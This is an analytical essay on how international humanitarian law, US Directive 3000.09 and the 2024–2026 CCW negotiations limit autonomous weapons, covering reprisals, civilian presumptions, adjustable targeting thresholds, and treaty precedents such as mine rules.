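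Michael Schmitt's article in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023) sets out the conditions that still apply to reprisals. A reprisal must aim to bring the enemy back to compliance with the law, not to take revenge. It must be a last resort, normally after a warning, and must not be excessive compared with the original violation. It must end once the enemy complies. Only the highest political or military authorities may order one, and British doctrine requires approval at Cabinet level. Field commanders and weapon operators could therefore never decide for themselves to enable a reprisal, even one that met the other conditions.

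States have gradually reduced the list of lawful targets for reprisals. The 1949 Conventions ban reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and shipwrecked, medical staff, and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I extends the ban to the rest of the civilian population, civilian objects, the natural environment and installations such as dams. This leaves the Protocol's parties mainly with enemy forces, which they may attack anyway, so a reprisal could differ from an ordinary attack only in its method. American military handbooks give the example of responding to an enemy's use of a forbidden weapon by using the same weapon against troops who are still fighting.

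Some states have resisted the ban on reprisals against civilians. Britain stated when it joined the Protocol that, if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, it would regard itself as "entitled to take measures otherwise prohibited". Germany and Italy made weaker qualifying statements. The United States has not joined, and its naval handbook still describes enemy civilians, apart from those the Fourth Convention protects, as possible objects of reprisal. American officials argued in the 1980s that the Protocol removed a deterrent that protected civilians on all sides.

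A reservation changes only a state's treaty obligations, so the state may still be bound by the same ban under customary law. In *Kupreškić* (2000), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that customary law does contain the ban. Britain's military manual called the tribunal's reasoning unconvincing. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, it is difficult to conclude that a firm rule has formed, though there is a trend towards one.

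Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, accepts much of the criticism of the tribunal but thinks it was probably right that customary law bans reprisals against civilians. He argues that opposition to the ban is weaker than it seems. When states voted on the Protocol's article protecting civilians, 77 of 94 supported it and only France voted against. Of the 16 that abstained, all but Thailand and Türkiye have since joined the Protocol, which now has 174 parties. But Moir doubts that the customary ban would bind Britain and the United States, because both have consistently objected to it.

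His doubt would disappear if the ban were peremptory, since a state cannot escape a peremptory norm by objecting. Whether Britain could lawfully bomb civilians in reprisal may therefore depend on whether this ban is among the "basic rules" that the International Law Commission did not list. The study group's wording, which covers hostilities directed at civilians, suggests that it is. British and American practice suggests that it is not, although a peremptory norm needs acceptance only by a very large and representative majority of states. No court has settled the question for either country.

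The practical case for reprisals has weakened as well. In the 1980s Iran and Iraq each attacked the other's cities while claiming a right of reprisal, and the American law of war manual warns of a "vicious cycle of counter-reprisals". The *Kupreškić* judges argued that war crimes trials now offer a better way to enforce the law. Their argument was more persuasive in 2000 than it is today, with retaliatory attacks common in several wars and few senior commanders on trial. But the lack of enforcement does not make reprisals more effective, because an enemy that believes its first attack was lawful will see the reprisal as a new crime and may retaliate.

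### Absolute bans, conditional protections and standards

The rules that bind a commander differ in how much they leave to judgment in each attack, and some are absolute bans. Nobody may deliberately attack civilians who are taking no part in the fighting, or attack anyone who is *hors de combat*. Nobody may deny quarter, which means ordering or threatening that there will be no survivors, or fighting on that basis. No military advantage justifies breaking these bans, so a general may not bomb a crowded market even if doing so would end the war.

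The ban on shooting someone who is surrendering is absolute, but troops must still work out whether he is surrendering. A white flag may mean surrender or only a wish to talk. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC also argues that a force could deny quarter without an explicit order, by sending swarms of autonomous weapons against people when the weapons cannot recognise surrender or wounds. This is one reason it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people.

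Other rules give protection that a person or place can lose. A hospital, for example, can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its medical work, such as directing artillery from the roof. The attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate. The presence of wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act, and neither does the presence of rifles that staff have taken from patients and not yet handed over. Even after the hospital loses its protection, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to patients and take precautions to spare them.

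Whether a civilian's act counts as taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on its purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them for profit, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he may be taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may then attack him while he does so.

Lawyers also disagree about when the protection returns. A farmer might lay roadside bombs several nights a week and work his fields by day. In the ICRC's view, he regains his protection after each attack unless he belongs to an armed group and fights for it continuously. The American manual rejects this "revolving door" for people who take part repeatedly. Both sides accept that protection depends on participation, but they would disagree about whether the farmer may be attacked while he works his fields.

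Proportionality and precautions are standards, which require judgement in every case. An attacker judging proportionality must count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm to civilians. If destroying a power station would stop the pumps that supply a town with water, the resulting illness belongs in the estimate. Courts judge the decision on the information available at the time. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive casualties.

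States disagree about how to measure the military advantage that is weighed against civilian harm. Some insist on counting the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. Suppose an army bombs a minor bridge to convince the enemy that its offensive will come from the north, when it will come from the south. Destroying the bridge may matter mainly because it deceives the enemy. Civilian deaths that would be unlawful if weighed against the loss of the bridge alone could then be lawful if weighed against the advantage of the whole operation. For an autonomous weapon that may make several strikes, the choice of measure affects how much harm its user can accept from each one.

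The precautions required depend on what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A brigade with three surveillance drones overhead can check a building more thoroughly than an infantry platoon under fire, and is legally expected to do so. But the brigade may not stop checking targets altogether. The duty to take feasible precautions is as binding as the ban on killing prisoners, though it leaves commanders much more to decide. Whether anyone can make such judgements before launching an autonomous weapon is a separate dispute.

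### Orders to break the law

Soldiers have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person in their position. A soldier who carries out such an order can be prosecuted even though a superior gave it.

In the classic case, from June 1918, the German submarine U-86 sank the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, and then fired on survivors in the lifeboats. The submarine's commander evaded trial, but in 1921 a German court convicted two of his officers. They had acted under his orders, but the court held that everyone knew it was unlawful to kill defenceless people in lifeboats. It sentenced each to four years in prison, though both escaped within months. The American manual still gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

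The duty to refuse unlawful orders works best with absolute bans. A junior officer can recognise that an order to shoot prisoners is unlawful without knowing about the wider battle. A pilot ordered to bomb a bridge usually cannot tell whether the attack would be disproportionate, because other people hold the casualty estimate and know how much the bridge matters. A pilot who sees a crowd of refugees on the bridge may be able to tell.

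The same difference would appear among the people who prepare an autonomous weapon. A technician would have to refuse an order to load a target profile that matched ambulances, but an order to lengthen the flight in the valley would look routine even though it endangered the farmers. Relying on subordinates to refuse is therefore a weak safeguard against unlawful changes to time and area, and someone who knows all the relevant facts has to check those changes.

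### When the attacker is in doubt

Attackers often do not know whether a person or building is protected. Additional Protocol I requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Britain joined the Protocol on the understanding that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. In the ICRC's view, too, the attacker need not be certain, but must ask whether there are enough indications in the particular situation to justify an attack.

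The United States long rejected the presumption of civilian status. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no such legal presumption. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

Suppose a drone crew sees a man digging beside a road at night. He could be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch. Under the 2023 text, the crew must treat him as protected until it has information that indicates otherwise, such as a second man unloading artillery shells. A careful crew following the 2015 text might have waited for the same information. The change matters most when the crew knows only that he is digging, because the manual now makes clear that he is protected if there is no further information.

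The revision sets no percentage for how strong the information must be, so governments can require stronger information in their rules of engagement. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed in drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Because that standard was policy, a later president could lower it, but could not lawfully order crews to attack people about whom they knew nothing.

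The presumption also has to be reapplied as the facts change. A drone crew might watch one truck for an evening. At six o'clock the truck is delivering flour to a bakery, and the crew may not attack it. At seven, enemy soldiers load it with ammunition for the front, and it becomes a military objective through its use. By eight they have emptied it, marked it with red crosses and assigned it solely to carrying the wounded, so it is protected again. The law is the same all evening, but a weapon that still relied on the seven o'clock classification would attack an ambulance at eight.

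## Leaving the limits to existing law and commanders

Some governments and military lawyers see the changing status of that truck as a reason to leave most limits on autonomous weapons to commanders. Diplomats drafting a treaty and engineers writing software years before the war can't know what the truck will carry at eight o'clock, but the people running the operation may. On this view, existing humanitarian law should remain the only fixed limit, and states and their commanders should set the area, duration, targets and degree of supervision for each mission.

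Supporters of this position accept that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, such as a munition that picks its targets at random. Supporters object to new bans on weapons that a careful commander could use lawfully.

### Thresholds for doubt and civilian harm

Two lawyers at the US Naval War College defended this position after Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argued that no autonomous weapon operates entirely without people, because someone has to program its parameters and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. The law can therefore apply to those people's choices, as it does with other weapons.

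One of those choices is how much doubt about a target should stop an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher took the law to forbid an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A weapon's software might estimate doubt from its sensor readings and hold fire above a set value, which people would choose and adjust to suit the operation. Schmitt and Thurnher admitted that software able to measure doubt reliably would be very hard to build.

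An invented example shows why people would need to adjust the value. Suppose a munition recognises 90 per cent of enemy tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 50 tanks and five civilian trucks, it would target 45 tanks and probably no trucks. In a town with five tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would target four or five tanks and about five civilian vehicles, so roughly half its targets would be civilian.

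Suppose a stricter value cuts the munition's mistakes to one civilian vehicle in 10,000, but the munition then finds only half the tanks. In the town, it would find two or three tanks and would probably spare every civilian vehicle. In the desert, it would miss 20 more tanks, and the stricter value would protect hardly anyone. A single value for all wars would be too loose for the town or too strict for the desert.

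Schmitt and Thurnher made a similar proposal for civilian harm. They thought software could estimate casualties with methods like the American collateral damage levels. Military advantage was harder to estimate because it depends on the wider battle. People would therefore set cautious limits in advance on how much harm to accept for each type of target, and revise them as the battle developed. A headquarters might accept one expected civilian death for destroying a tank during an enemy offensive, but none after the offensive had failed.

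With such a cap, the weapon would attack without human approval whenever its estimate fell below the cap, so whoever set the cap would already have judged proportionality. The casualty threshold in American practice instead sends a strike to a higher commander for a decision. Planners would also need to limit the total, because a cap of one expected death per strike would still allow 20 expected deaths in 20 strikes.

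The two lawyers expected armies to adopt autonomous weapons because a single remotely piloted drone can need scores of people, human operators may be too slow, and an enemy can jam the link between them and the drone. Jamming is also a problem for the proposal, because a jammed weapon cannot receive a new cap. People could then adjust the values only before launch. A headquarters could reduce the problem by making the values expire, so that a munition out of contact would stop attacking after 20 minutes, for example.

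Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon was past the design stage in 2013. That reason no longer holds. Just Security describes the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed it in February 2025. But the case for adjustable thresholds does not depend on whether such weapons exist, and people can now test it on real ones.

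### Distinction as a rule about use

A more recent defence, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, December 2025), argues that the duty to attack only lawful targets mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. When two regular armies fight, they spend much of their effort destroying equipment, and a machine can recognise a tank fairly easily.

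The article gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for tanks. That flaw does not make the weapon itself unlawful, but using it near a building site might be unlawful. Even there, an attack could be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour was critical, no available weapon was more discriminating, and the expected civilian harm was not excessive. The commander has to make that assessment for each place.

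Critics reply that a machine cannot tell when a soldier intends to surrender. According to the article, the law protects a soldier who clearly expresses that intention, so a machine does not have to infer it, and some machines can already recognise the usual gestures, such as raised hands.

Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise. The article compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a man before firing, with a helicopter crew, who cannot. The law judges each on the information reasonably available at the time, so an autonomous weapon attacking from a distance would not have to identify every wounded soldier either.

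Attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets, so they cannot use that argument to excuse a mistake if they chose a weapon with poor sensors when a better one was available. The sensors on a small drone hovering over the trench may show nearly as much as the infantryman can see, and its users could then be expected to spare more of the wounded. The article's case is most convincing for wars between uniformed forces, which it treats separately from wars where fighters look like civilians.

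### Rules of engagement for military AI

If commanders set the limits, they need a way to record them and decide who may change them. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues in his Lieber Institute article that rules of engagement can serve this purpose. Drafters could add ethical limits for a particular technology and write different rules for different systems.

Vestner suggests several things that such rules could specify:

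- the zone or list of tasks for which operators may use the system;
- whether people control it directly, share control with it or supervise it;
- time checks, and targets that it must or must not engage;
- which unexpected events the system should flag, and when the operator must tell a superior;
- when a commander must take legal advice, and whether an algorithm that has developed new features needs another legal review.

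Changes would follow what Vestner calls a "cascading letter of authority", which states who at each level of command may alter a given parameter. The table of settings for the valley mission could serve as a simple version of such a letter. If the munitions met a type of radar they had not been tested against, the crew would have to refer the matter to a higher level of command.

The proposal is practical because armed forces already have the drafters, legal advisers and procedures. Its weakness is that settings affect one another, as the flight time and the danger to the farmers did in the valley. The drafters would need to know which combinations of settings are dangerous and who may change each setting. Vestner also expects rules of engagement to help apply any future international law, so governments could adopt his system and still negotiate a treaty.

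### What Russia, Türkiye and the United States argue

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 an expert group there agreed on elements for a possible instrument, but several governments still oppose new binding rules.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* provides a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting held that month. Russia's delegate said there that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons using AI, that these weapons have large advantages, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or bans. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form the control takes. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that "a myriad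 of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Under Russia's approach, one state could require a person to approve each target while another required only that a person switch the weapon on, and both could say they had human control.

Hours before the expert group adopted its text, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. In Türkiye's view, a weapon may also perform autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has authorised beforehand. This is close to Schmitt and Thurnher's position.

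One difficulty with relying on existing law is that states do not all have the same obligations. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so its delegate also said in the statement that "must" in the text binds each state only to the extent of its existing duties, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting those duties as customary law. If existing law is the only fixed limit, some of its details will be fixed for Germany but open to argument for Türkiye or the United States.

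The United States has long argued that autonomy can help protect civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it gave examples such as munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, and urged states to encourage such technology instead of stigmatising it. UNN's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that the United States and Russia weakened the draft text during that year's talks, and that the text lost a requirement for a person to check the target before a strike.

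The Pentagon applies similar reasoning to its suppliers. Early in 2026 it adopted a policy that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under this policy, a company could no longer forbid fully autonomous weapons in its contract, as Anthropic had tried to do. In a statement reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use.

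### Directive 3000.09

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The most recent confirmed text is therefore the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

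Under that text, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left it flexible because the right level depends on the situation. For example, someone might only need to switch on a ship's gun and watch it defend against a missile, while a person might need to approve every target for a munition searching a town.

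The directive does not require this approval every time, though people often assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written at CSIS, a Washington research institute, before the 2023 revision, says that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense that the new version did not prohibit any particular weapon.

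The directive relies mainly on testing and approval. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. In the valley, a munition that could not reliably stay within a 40-minute limit would fail this requirement, however well it recognized targets.

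Many autonomous weapons also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defence may waive the review for an urgent military need.

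A weapon that has passed the review needs fresh approval only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Smaller software changes after operational testing still require regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the safety features continue to work.

A commander could therefore shorten the munitions' flight in the valley without approval from Washington. Adding a second model of military radar to the approved library would at least require tests. Adapting the munition to attack trucks in a city would probably require a new senior review, since the targets and surroundings would change. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so officials must decide which changes qualify, and a service that wants to avoid delay has a reason to call a change minor.

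The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves another gap. Such a weapon may attack only targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against one formation of tanks, which splits up to hide before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. If they may, a weapon that did not have to go through the senior review could search for targets much as an autonomous weapon does.

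### Policy that can change overnight

Critics of this approach mainly object that a government can change its own policy overnight, often in secret. Deputy secretaries of defence approved both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive without needing a vote in Congress. The June 2026 memorandum ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security matters. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A government could make such a weapon autonomous without altering the machine, although under the 2023 text it would then need a senior review or a waiver.

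Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether officials follow the policy. Human Rights Watch has asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers, and points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The finding shows that a published policy is weak evidence of what the department's engineers are doing, but it does not prove that anyone skipped a weapons review, because the guidelines are broader than the directive.

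Congress has begun to restrict this freedom. Its *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to give notice of waivers. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process and the human judgement requirement into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require a way for operators to intervene, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the weapons work, although that year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

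Defenders of existing law reply that changing policy cannot legalise an unlawful attack. If the Pentagon abolished Directive 3000.09, a commander who sent a munition against surrendering soldiers would still commit a war crime. A government can also tighten its policy quickly. The Pentagon's 2023 presumption of protected status took effect without the years of negotiation that a treaty would need.

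Letting commanders adjust settings in the field can also save civilians. Usually this requires making a setting stricter, which a tighten-only rule would allow, but sometimes it requires loosening one. Suppose a radar truck has stopped at a crossroads beside a busy market, where an attack would be lawful but would probably kill two people. The munition has three minutes left before its time limit. If the mission commander may add 20 minutes, the crew can wait for the truck to return to open country. If nobody may extend the flight, the crew must either attack beside the market, as some crews will, or let the truck escape.

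The reply that the law still binds is strongest for absolute bans, because a secret order to shoot prisoners is as unlawful as a public one. It is weaker for proportionality and precautions, where the law leaves room for judgement and a government can move from cautious to permissive settings without clearly breaking a rule. In the town with 500 civilian vehicles, a headquarters could return to the looser value for doubt and raise the expected number of mistaken targets from almost none to about five. Residents would see the burnt-out cars but not know that anyone had changed a setting.

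## Fixing limits by treaty

If a headquarters returned to the looser threshold for doubt, hardly anyone outside the army would notice, and humanitarian law sets no numerical limit that the change would breach. Austria, the ICRC and many other states and organisations therefore want a treaty to fix some limits, so that no single government can relax them during a war. Commanders would still choose many values for each mission.

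### What the Red Cross and its allies propose

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to adopt two bans and a set of restrictions on autonomous weapons. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A munition that kept learning in flight might fall under it, because the crew launching it could not tell which vehicles it would attack an hour later. The second ban would cover weapons that target people.

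For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict them to situations such as those where no civilians are present, and require a person to supervise them who can switch them off in time. A rule against using them among civilians would have kept the munition out of the town with 500 civilian vehicles, whatever value the headquarters chose for doubt.

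In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. They might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread. Armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them, and police forces might use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary.

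The ICRC's proposed ban would apply to weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that comes almost unchanged from treaty definitions of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would cover how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed, so a commander would violate it by loading a the profile of a walking soldier into a munition designed to attack tanks. It would not protect a crew inside a tank, because the target profile would represent the tank. If the crew climbed out and ran, the ban would prohibit the munition from pursuing them.

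The restriction to military objectives by nature addresses the risk that a target's status will change before the strike. A tank or a warship will almost certainly still be a military objective when the weapon reaches it. The ICRC contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries troops for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. The ammunition truck that became an ambulance within an hour is a similar case. Under the ICRC's rule, nobody could send an autonomous weapon to look for either vehicle.

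Other supporters of a treaty emphasize different points. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants "meaningful human control" over weapons. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without such control. Human Rights Watch, which called for a ban in 2012, now backs a treaty that combines bans with regulations. Austria wants a new protocol to the CCW that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", as its delegate put it in September, according to the United Nations transcript.

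Diplomats call this combination of bans and restrictions the two-tier approach. Brazil endorsed it on behalf of 42 countries in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which also cited the CCW's existing protocols as a model.

### Mines and torpedoes

Governments have fixed the behaviour of weapons by treaty before, sometimes with numerical limits. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that exploded when a ship touched them. Some drifted into shipping lanes and kept sinking boats after the war ended. A Chinese delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of his countrymen.

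The conference responded with the Eighth Hague Convention, which contains three design rules:

- a contact mine without an anchor must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it;
- an anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose;
- a torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

A captain could not lawfully set drifting mines to stay live for six hours, however useful that might be in a particular battle. The rule limits what a weapon may do once nobody controls it, and loitering munitions raise the same problem. A similar rule for the munitions in the valley would require them to become harmless a set number of minutes after they lost their data link.

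The Hague rules had weaknesses. Britain had wanted to ban drifting contact mines altogether, and the one-hour limit was a compromise. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention also applied only if every country in the war had joined it, so one country outside it could free all the others from its rules.

The CCW's Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, sets more exact figures for landmines. Its strictest design rules apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could remain unexploded after 30 days, but no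 more than 10 could still work after 120 days.

Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand may use either mines that meet the same figures or longer-lasting ones inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. The protocol thus lets an army control the surroundings instead of the weapon, much as a navy can use a crude target profile if it first clears the area of civilian aircraft.

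States that could not comply at once could put off the protocol's self-destruction rules for older mines until nine years after it entered into force, and China and Russia both did so. Campaigners thought the protocol far too weak. In 1997 a large group of states adopted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, the Ottawa Convention, outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

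These precedents support a treaty limit on an autonomous weapon's flight time, or a required shutdown mechanism, better than they support a single accuracy figure. A manufacturer can test how often a mine destroys itself after 30 days, and the result depends little on who lives near the minefield. A treaty could set flight times and shutdown mechanisms in much the same way. The error rate of a target profile, however, depends heavily on the surroundings, as the difference between the desert and the town showed, so a weapon could meet a fixed accuracy figure in one place and fail to meet it in another.

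The CCW also contains a precedent for banning a type of weapon by its purpose. In 1995 its members prohibited laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely adopted them. The ban is narrow, so soldiers can still use lasers to measure distance or guide bombs.

### The Geneva talks from 2013

In 2013 the parties to the CCW asked for a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and states then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In its 2023 report, the group mentioned limits on target types and on the duration and scope of a weapon's operation.

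That year the parties gave the group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore lead to a binding treaty, a political declaration or nothing at all. The group had to agree on them by consensus, so in practice any of the CCW's 128 parties could block them. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat, chaired 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and circulated a draft, the "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on.

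Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, slightly more than half of the convention's members.

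The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Such votes show how widely states are concerned about these weapons, but they create no treaty obligations, and a state can vote for a resolution and still oppose a ban.

### When setting the targets counts as choosing them

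A treaty's limits apply only to the weapons its definition covers. An army might argue that a weapon is not autonomous if people have programmed its targets. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), ruled this argument out by treating a weapon as autonomous if it could identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person had set "the parameters of the target(s)".

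The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses its definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 keeps the core of the December definition, but it describes the weapons and other components as "operating together" and adds that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This last phrase could suggest an exemption for munitions that attack unmanned radars. Before the group adopted the paragraph, however, the chair told delegates that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

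According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also explained that the report treats a weapon as autonomous if people choose a category of target and the machine decides which objects in it to attack. The weapon falls outside the definition if people choose "a specific group of targets" themselves, such as one formation they have identified. A United Nations transcript shows that a delegation had argued during the final week that people who have picked the specific targets have already made the critical judgement, so the exact moment of the attack should not matter.

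Under the chair's reading, the munitions in the valley are autonomous weapons because the planners gave them a type of radar and an area to search, and left them to find the targets. If a scout had first located two particular radars and the crew had sent the munitions to attack those two, they would have been outside the definition for that mission.

The chair's example does not settle whether drones are still attacking a specific group if the group moves, for instance if a formation of tanks scatters before the drones sent against it arrive. Directive 3000.09 leaves the same question open. A state could also later dispute the chair's explanation, because it is a statement he made for the record.

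Sari instead thinks the definition may be too wide. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon could work without, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under the new wording, "operating together", Sari argues that a distant sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data into an attack, and its owner might then have to submit it to a legal review. The chair told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones.

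### Target types, time, area and number of attacks

The December draft listed a few measures that states should take to keep human judgement and control over autonomous weapons. One was to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. These four limits each have a row in the table of settings for the valley.

The measure contained no figures, so a state could comply with a limit of 40 minutes for one munition and nine hours for another. The draft did restrict the settings somewhat, because the limits were meant to ensure that the people responsible for the weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. If planners extended the flight in the valley to two hours without asking who would be in the fields after sunrise, they could no longer anticipate the effects, and the longer setting would breach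 the measure. The same setting might be allowed if they first confirmed that the fields would be empty.

States were familiar with this idea from the 2023 report. On 3 September, the day before adoption, the chair circulated a revised draft. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that one paragraph in the section on human control essentially followed the language of the 2023 report, with added detail to make it usable in practice. He did not propose any maximum values, so the limits remain adjustable and each state sets their bounds.

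### Changes by the machine

Under another measure in the December draft, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. For example, a munition that found no radars in its assigned area could not extend its search to the next valley on its own.

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers raised concerns about the word "significantly" when the chair consulted them online in January. The word allows a weapon to make small changes, but nobody has agreed how small. Flying 50 metres outside the box to avoid a storm is probably insignificant in open desert, but in the valley it could bring the munition within range of a house.

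In September the chair chose to use "material" throughout the text because he thought words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. An engineer cannot work out from "material" how many metres the software may allow, though lawyers may find the term more familiar. Türkiye's statement about functions authorised beforehand concerned this paragraph and gave navigation and self-protection as examples.

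This measure restricts the machine but not its users. A commander who extended the search from 40 minutes to four hours, or replaced the radar profile with one for trucks, would supply the human intervention that the measure requires. Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the measure's purpose as ensuring that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. The measure does not specify which human, so a launch crew and a defence minister would have the same power to loosen a setting unless their own government's rules distinguished between them.

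### Deactivation

Under the December draft, states should also ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" incorporate a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition that loses its data link and can no longer be recalled would still meet the standard if it later destroyed itself. The July 2026 draft kept the measure, and Human Rights Watch urged states to retain it in the last week of talks.

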